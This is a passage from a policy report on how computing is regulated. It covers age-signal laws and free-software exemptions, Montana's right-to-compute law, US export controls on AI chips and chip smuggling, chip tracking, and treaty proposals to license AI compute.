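| Who has duties | Makers and sellers of connected products | Operating system providers, app stores and developers | Providers with a commercial app store, the stores and their apps | Operating system providers and app developers |
| Main duty | Meet security requirements and supply updates | Ask for the user's age and pass on a bracket | Ask for the user's age and pass on a bracket | Determine the user's age by an approved method |
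| Free software | Exempt unless its maker earns money from it | Operating systems exempt | Operating systems and apps exempt if people may install modified versions | Not exempt |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | $7,500 per child | $7,500 per child | $10,000 per violation |
| Main duties start | December 2027 | January 2027 | July 2028 | One year after it becomes law |

An age check that resists evasion is very hard to build into software that people may change. A volunteer project could pay a company to verify its users' ages, but anyone able to edit the system's code could delete the check and share the edited copy. To prevent that, the computer would have to refuse altered operating systems, as an iPhone does. New York's bill does not require such a lock, but if the state enforced the bill strictly against free operating systems, it would have to either require one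 or accept that users could avoid the check.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act in April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports the law, calls it the first of its kind in the world. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right on the state constitution's protections of property and free expression. American courts had already treated source code as speech in the encryption cases of the 1990s, but Montana's law also covers owning and using computers.

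The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources that infringe fundamental rights to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) adds that the interest must be one that less restrictive means cannot achieve. A rule like China's Green Dam order, which called for a filter on every new computer, would probably fail this test because the state could offer the filter to parents who wanted it. A ban on using software to defraud people would probably pass.

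The Act protects only lawful purposes, and the legislature decides what is lawful. A later legislature can amend or repeal it. The Act does not bind the federal government, which controls exports and signs treaties. It also does not restrict private companies, so Apple may still refuse apps in Montana. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature accepted only compelling interests "in public health or safety", but the enacted text omits those words, which gives the state more grounds to act.

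By March 2026 three other states were considering similar bills, according to the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that supports them. Ohio's had received four committee hearings, New Hampshire's had received one, and South Carolina's had gone to committee. Some New Hampshire legislators also wanted to put the right into the state constitution, where it would be harder to repeal.

The Mackinac Center argues that such laws give a state a competitive advantage, because AI companies will know that it protects their freedom to innovate. This is the critics' argument about lost competitiveness in reverse, and the centre offers no figures for it. Its account of Montana's law also quotes words that the legislature had removed. According to that account, the law requires companies to have a way to return AI systems to human control within a reasonable time and to review risks every year. Even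 the law's supporters therefore accept some conditions on how people use computers.

### Why the rules stop at sellers

Age-signal laws rely on an identifiable operator whom the state can hold accountable, as ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026) observes. The Cyber Resilience Act is much the same, since both kinds of law depend on sellers who are easy to find and want to stay in the market.

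Exempting free operating systems does little to weaken a law meant to improve protection for most people. Linux runs on a few per cent of desktop computers, and even if some teenagers install it to avoid the age signal, the law can still help millions of younger children. European security rules can similarly make most products safer while exempting hobbyists' programs.

A law meant to keep one dangerous program off every computer would fail if it exempted software given away for free. The program's author could release it for free, and anyone could run it on a free operating system. Removing the exemption would burden honest volunteers, and it would not recall copies already released, as the American government found when Zimmermann gave away PGP.

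Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Denver made concessions to free software developers after hearing their objections. Doubts about enforcement were probably not the only reason, since the concessions were popular with programmers and did not burden the large companies. Brazil may show what happens without such concessions. Its law protecting children online still applies to GrapheneOS, according to Tom's Hardware, and GrapheneOS has said it will not comply with age-verification mandates.

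## Export controls and tracking features on AI chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than free software because only a few factories make them and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted chip exports to limit how much AI computing China can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the encryption controls of the late 1990s under an earlier name, decides who needs a licence. Its rules affect Nvidia most, since the American company sells most of the world's AI chips, but they also apply to foreign companies whose products depend on American technology.

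### What needs a licence

The first US rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, as well as computers containing them and some of the machines used to make them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It applied to chips that were fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Nvidia cut this speed to 400 gigabytes a second on its two best chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

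In October 2023 BIS began to assess chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules. It scores about 2,400 and initially needed no licence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, equal in TPP to about 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models for users.

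China could also obtain chips through other countries, so in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy freely, while China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused. Most other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, were each limited to 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The rule also required licences to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden companies and offend friendly countries by placing them in the second tier. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, so the effects of a worldwide quota are unknown.

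Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed case by case applications to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) requires that an American laboratory test samples from each shipment, that the sales not make American customers wait longer for their own chips, and that China receive no more than half as many of the chips as the United States. BIS normally refuses applications to sell China faster chips. It expected the policy to bring about 100 extra applications a year, far fewer than an office that licensed software would receive.

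Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new rule that requires a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and about twenty other places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, that many H100s would need about a year to do 10^25 operations. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia,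 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the seller reports its shipments every month.

Customer checks bring chip controls closer to the surveillance that critics predict. Data centres abroad have to find out who owns their customers, and a supplier must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Officials can get ownership records and lists of shipments but do not see customers' programs or data, so the checks are much more like a bank's questions to a new client than China's Green Dam filter.

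The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The cost to Nvidia is also disputed. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia would lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that other customers were already waiting for the chips and that total revenue would not change. Both could be right, since Jefferies may have counted the customers Nvidia would lose but not those waiting to replace them.

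### Smuggled chips

Estimates of how many chips have reached China illegally vary by a factor of five or more. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced one of the first careful estimates for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), they estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

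Grunewald and Fist (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips in server listings and 400 in listings for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate and different sellers can advertise the same stock. They therefore combined the listings with other reports in a model that gives a range of estimates.

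Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. It estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is well supported, but the rest depends on how much smuggling has gone undiscovered.

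Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference. So could some lawful trade, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sent. A Malaysian server sold through Hong Kong might therefore appear only in China's total.

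The organisations that smuggle AI chips are large. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress in 2025 described eight smuggling networks that journalists had interviewed, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report. The charges are not convictions, but the size of the case suggests that large-scale smuggling no longer depends on individuals carrying chips in suitcases.

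Smuggling has weakened the controls but not made them useless. Buyers of smuggled chips pay more, get no support from the maker and may lose their money if customs officers find the shipment. If Epoch's median estimate is right, about two-thirds of China's AI computing still came from lawful imports or Chinese factories, which American rules could influence. Encryption controls worked far less well against Philip Zimmermann's PGP, because a single copy abroad could be duplicated for everyone.

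Middlemen now face more pressure. The November rule allows import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia's trade minister said that month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The United States has also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, to adopt similar controls. But ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, still expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

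### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make smuggling easier to detect. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that AI chips sent abroad have a way to show whether they have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 text, which lets the department choose among several methods, including visits to data centres and signals from the chips themselves. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. The objection seems sound, because people can prepare for an inspection they expect.

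Location signals work by timing how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. The server sends a random number for the chip to sign, as in remote attestation. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer after five milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. That area includes Kuala Lumpur but no part of mainland China. A late answer proves much less, because an ordinary network delay can make a nearby chip seem distant.

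The signal would identify the chip and its rough area, but not its address, its present owner or the program it is running. It would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting the chip over the internet, which is why the November rule requires data centres to check their customers. A missing signal would be hard to interpret, since the chip might be in China, broken, or in a bank that allows no outside connections. The requirement would apply only to chips shipped after it takes effect, so it would not help locate chips already in China.

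The chip industry's public and private statements differed on whether chip tracking was feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for American audits. This largely settles whether tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

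The effect on sales is still uncertain. Sputnik reported that three companies that develop location technology told congressional leaders that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales. Those companies would profit from the mandate, while the industry association, whose members would bear the cost, fears lost exports. Foreign buyers would mainly worry that a chip able to report its location might also report other information. Nvidia tried to address this in December 2025, when it introduced an optional version of its software and said it expected to publish the code that runs on customers' machines. The Act calls only for location or inventory checks, whereas some treaty proposals would use chips that need a licence to run.

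Congress had not passed the Act by early December 2026, but its chances were good. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that legislators from both parties attached it and two other bills to the Senate's annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict their chipmaking machines further. The bills gained new momentum from an investigation into one of Nvidia's Singapore customers and from a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job.

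Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December the leaders of both houses and the last committee chairman had agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at most a 65 per cent chance that a couple of the measures would become law, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

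### The H20 dispute

The Chip Security Act was only two months old, and far from becoming law, when Chinese officials began to use it against Nvidia.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the government promised to grant the licences. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking features, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's chips could already be located and switched off remotely.

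Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on 5 August that they should not have them, because criminals would find and use them, and he cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a warning. Nvidia was addressing two governments, since the Chinese regulator was accusing it of having backdoors in its chips and American legislators were asking for something similar.

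A week later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H20 if it gave the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the law bars BIS from charging for licences. Bloomberg then reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for them. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October. It had earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025.

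The H200 fared a little better. President Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025, this time with a 25 per cent charge, which the government could collect as an import tariff because the chips had to pass through the United States. By January, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was saying China was "rejecting" the chip, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, but some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

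Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. According to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, that was about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue, which had doubled in a year. On 17 November Kress said the shipments had ended. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

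| Period | American rule | Chinese position | Nvidia's sales of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| To April 2025 | H20 needs no licence | Allows purchases | About 1.5 million H20s in all |
| April to July 2025 | H20 needs a licence, and none arrives | Allows purchases | Almost none |
| August to December 2025 | H20 allowed for 15% of proceeds | Discourages purchases | About $50 million in the quarter to October |
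| January to November 2026 | H200 allowed case by case, with a 25% charge | Blocks most imports | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, then none |

The table separates the American ban from the Chinese one fairly well. American rules caused the whole loss between April and July 2025, and they have kept Nvidia's fastest chips out of China since 2022. From August 2025 Nvidia could sell the H20 there, and later the H200, but Chinese officials stopped most companies from buying them.

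It is harder to establish whether those officials acted out of distrust. Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in an Nvidia chip. If the government had believed its own accusation, it would probably have ordered companies to remove their H20s and refused to let in any H200s. Large Chinese companies evidently still wanted Nvidia's chips, and smugglers had customers for hundreds of thousands of them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing may have used its security complaints to press for technical disclosures and better chips. Pride may also have mattered. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology, which Chinese leaders found insulting, according to the Financial Times.

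China's policy of replacing imports therefore explains most of the loss after August 2025. Nvidia's Chinese customers, unlike most foreign customers of American cloud companies, could not decide for themselves whether to buy. Distrust probably matters for government and military computers, and it gave officials a respectable reason for a policy they had already chosen, as the Snowden disclosures did when China dropped Cisco. But the American bill made the accusation plausible before any chip had a tracking feature, so a proposal alone can damage trust if a government wants a reason to act.

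### A lost market or a longer lead

Huang argued for years that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors, and there is good evidence that it has. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. Moore Threads, another designer, sold shares in Shanghai that December, and their price rose more than fivefold on the first day. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" the drive for self-reliance while making limited progress towards their goals. But in 2014 China had already adopted a policy of leading the world in every part of the industry by 2030, so it would have backed these companies anyway, perhaps with less urgency and fewer willing customers.

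China could also retaliate. In May 2025 BIS began requiring licences to export chip-design software to China. American firms dominate that market, and China could not quickly replace them. BIS dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers needed. The episode fits the two-state game earlier in this report, except that the punished country was the one that had imposed the controls.

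Losing revenue in China has not slowed Nvidia much, because it has been selling everything it can make, and other buyers take the chips it cannot sell there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the Chinese market could soon be worth $50 billion a year, though he was lobbying for access to it. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose sales by being shut out of a market that size. By then, Chinese chipmakers might also be selling abroad.

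The case for the controls rests on how far behind Chinese chipmakers still are. In mid-2025 American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and its best chip roughly matched Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, controls on chipmaking machines raise the cost of large-scale production, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Epoch therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, whenever they can get them, for at least the next few years. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours strict controls, adds in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that China struggles with the fast memory and the packaging that AI chips need.

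Chinese output may be larger than the officials thought. Epoch's report on smuggling implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from lawful imports and its own factories. ChinaTalk estimates that lawful purchases from foreign companies made up about 460,000 of these, which would leave roughly 700,000 from Chinese makers. This figure is rough because the two sources may not cover the same months or count chips the same way, but it suggests that Chinese makers had supplied about as much computing power as smugglers.

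Oddly, Beijing's refusal of the H200 adds to the case for the controls. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have given Chinese companies nearly as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to 2025. The Chinese government was willing to give that up, at least for a time, to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers. The decision hurt Chinese AI companies, which had already complained about the American controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

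Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It is unclear how much of it the controls caused, since American companies also spend far more and started earlier. Chinese laboratories had trained on smuggled chips and on chips they bought legally before each new rule, so the gap might have been wider if the controls had worked as intended.

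Use of Chinese models has grown much faster than the gap with American models has closed. According to FDD Action, their share of the world's AI token use, a measure of how much text AI models process, rose from about 1 per cent in 2025 to about 30 per cent in 2026. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and they are often cheap. American chip controls do not stop a customer in Brazil or Germany from choosing one. A seven-month lead would do little to protect American sales of AI services, since many customers evidently do not need the best model. The lead is more useful to a government that fears what the most capable models could do in a war, or that wants time to prepare for a dangerous capability before a rival has it.

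## Proposals to license AI computing by treaty

American chip controls slow China's AI companies but don't limit what American companies build. Some researchers think sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous whoever owned it, so they want the United States and China to limit AI computing together and inspect each other. Their proposals would extend today's export licences into a worldwide licensing system for large groups of AI chips, while leaving nearly all software alone.

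### Why the proposals regulate chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) give the usual reasons for regulating AI through its chips. A data centre that trains advanced models is hard to hide because it fills a large building and uses as much electricity as a town. Sellers can withhold chips, but not a program that is already on the internet. Officials can count chips and work out how much computing they could do in a month. Very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Officials had none of these advantages when they tried to contain the encryption program PGP.

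Limiting chips makes sense only if computing power is a fair guide to how dangerous an AI model is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but because nobody can reliably predict that before training, they use compute instead. Compute is the amount of computation that goes into a model, and they measure it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

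Governments have already used compute thresholds for milder regulation. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the American AI Diffusion Rule, now withdrawn, used 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would reduce a licensing office's workload, but people who propose treaties expect to have to lower it, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

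Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals from 2025: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column converts computing speeds into the equivalent number of H100s.

| Proposal | Forbids training above | Requires approval or monitoring above | Licenses or monitors groups of chips above |
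|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

The strictest ban starts at a thousandth of the loosest, because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model.

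### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could be made safe, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and send inspectors to each other's data centres.

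By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3 × 10^24. The ban would let people keep using those models but not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over all the training code, give officials supervised access to the data, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. This is software licensing, but only for AI training programs. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

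To enforce these limits, members would move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own more. Each country would have 120 days to compile a register of its chips' locations and serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until officials had certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of small groups of chips might have to move them into someone else's building and use them remotely.

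Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. The draft allows cameras, measurements of power use, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. With 2025 methods, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but hinder training. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

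Military and intelligence sites could get lighter inspections. Scher and colleagues think governments would not accept the treaty otherwise, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

The draft's surprise inspections have a similar weakness. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously. The council's founding members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries could still use satellites and informers. But compliance in the two-state game described earlier depended on the chance of detection, which a suspect could lower by using its veto.

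The draft treaty would let members keep and buy AI chips under supervision, and would normally prevent other countries from getting any. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, if those failed, take stronger measures to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

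### The ban on research

The draft also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban covers research on better chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because chip limits would otherwise lose their effect as methods improved. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold when it appeared, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

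Enforcing the ban would require monitoring researchers. Each member would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics, and any of them might have a useful idea.

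The draft's main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that wanted to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. The draft also cites the American controls on encryption, which faced a First Amendment objection. A treaty that banned publishing AI research would face the same objection, but the government would have a stronger claim of danger.

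### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a less restrictive deal called Plan A. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to superintelligence. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

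Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, described the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would supervise the few factories that make AI chips, trace the chips already sold, and move them all to data centres that each side could audit. The AI Futures Project calls these data centres "whitesites" and estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The two sides would not have to trust each other, because each could see nearly everything the other was training.

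Companies would keep training better models, up to a ceiling that both governments raised at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would stop at models about as capable as the most gifted people, and spend roughly a decade using them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a cap on the growth of computing power. Companies would trade permits, and the proceeds would fund a dividend to citizens.

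Plan A takes the opposite approach to research from the draft treaty, requiring companies to publish their methods so that any firm with enough permitted chips could match the leaders. In the scenario, about ten companies across three to six countries each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. This would allow more competition than a research ban, but it would also spread methods for training capable models on fewer chips. The AI Futures Project accepts that the deal could not last for ever. Alexander explains that stopping technical progress entirely might require measures that seemed authoritarian, so the plan is to finish the safety work within a decade or two.

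The deal would also have to still work if a secret project were using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation depends on how much more the project could do with better methods, which Plan A would publish.

### Home computers and open-weight models

Plan A would leave existing phones and laptops alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Small chips exchange data slowly and have little memory. Even with dedicated AI chips, the largest training run so far on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. The Chinese government might conceivably commandeer enough computers,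 but it could not do so in secret.

The plan changes if factories seem likely to double their output of consumer hardware, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present rates. Governments might then limit production with tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or both. Alexander says nobody would need a licence to buy a laptop, and that at worst the buyer would pay a tax.

A chip that cannot train AI would be hard to design. Training consists mostly of multiplication and addition, which games and video also need, so a designer could slow training but not prevent it. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast new graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep the cards available for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia mistakenly released software that lifted the limit on one model. By May 2022 a mining company was advertising software that restored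 full speed. A limit on training might still help, because forbidden training would need millions of altered machines working together, while a miner profited from altering one.

From 2030, Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, but he doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion to train, compared with more than $100 million for the most recent open-weight ones. He adds that nobody would search people's computers for old models. The ban would apply to the few large companies able to train new ones.

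### Chips that need a renewable licence

Inspectors would have much less work if chips stopped working without regular permission. James Petrie described one way to do this in a 2024 paper on "offline licensing". The chip's built-in software contains the regulator's public key, much as an iPhone contains Apple's. The regulator signs a short file with the chip's serial number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10^21 FLOP. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is unused, and counts its operations. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner supplies a new licence. With that allowance, an H100 working at half its top speed would need a new licence about every 23 days.

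The owner could load the licence file from a memory stick, so the chip would never need an internet connection. A smuggled chip would stop working within weeks, whereas a location check only shows that it may have been diverted. The regulator would learn who was requesting licences but not what the chips were doing. Before refusing a licence, it would need other evidence that the chips were being used for a forbidden training run and not, for example, a customer service chatbot.

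Petrie thought that makers could add a licensing lock to existing chips within about a year, through a software update, if the chips had certain security features. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 had them. Someone with physical access to a chip and expensive equipment might still defeat the lock, but doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be hard. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install the update, so inspectors would still need to know where the chips were.

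Both treaty proposals include a way to switch chips off. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually halt the work of any licensed data centre. If every chip needed licences signed by both governments, either could do the same by refusing to sign. A hospital in Germany or a bank in India would then depend on the goodwill of Washington and Beijing for its computing. China has already objected to a suspected off switch in Nvidia's chips, and other countries might object more strongly to a real one.

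The measures that are ready now are the most intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals and considered it technically sufficient to gather chips in monitored buildings, give inspectors continuous access, and cut the power if doubts remained. They also think authorities could already track every new chip from the factory. Less intrusive methods, such as cryptographic proof of what a company trained, are not finished. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that would resist a competent state, and knew of no significant progress as of late 2025. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one to two years, and says he has recommended grants to organisations developing it.

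### What sixteen chips could train

The draft treaty would leave up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Each can do about 10^15 FLOP a second, so 16 of them, busy half the time, would do about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. At that rate they would take about four years to reach the 10^24 FLOP that the draft forbids. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume less precise numbers, which the chips process twice as fast.

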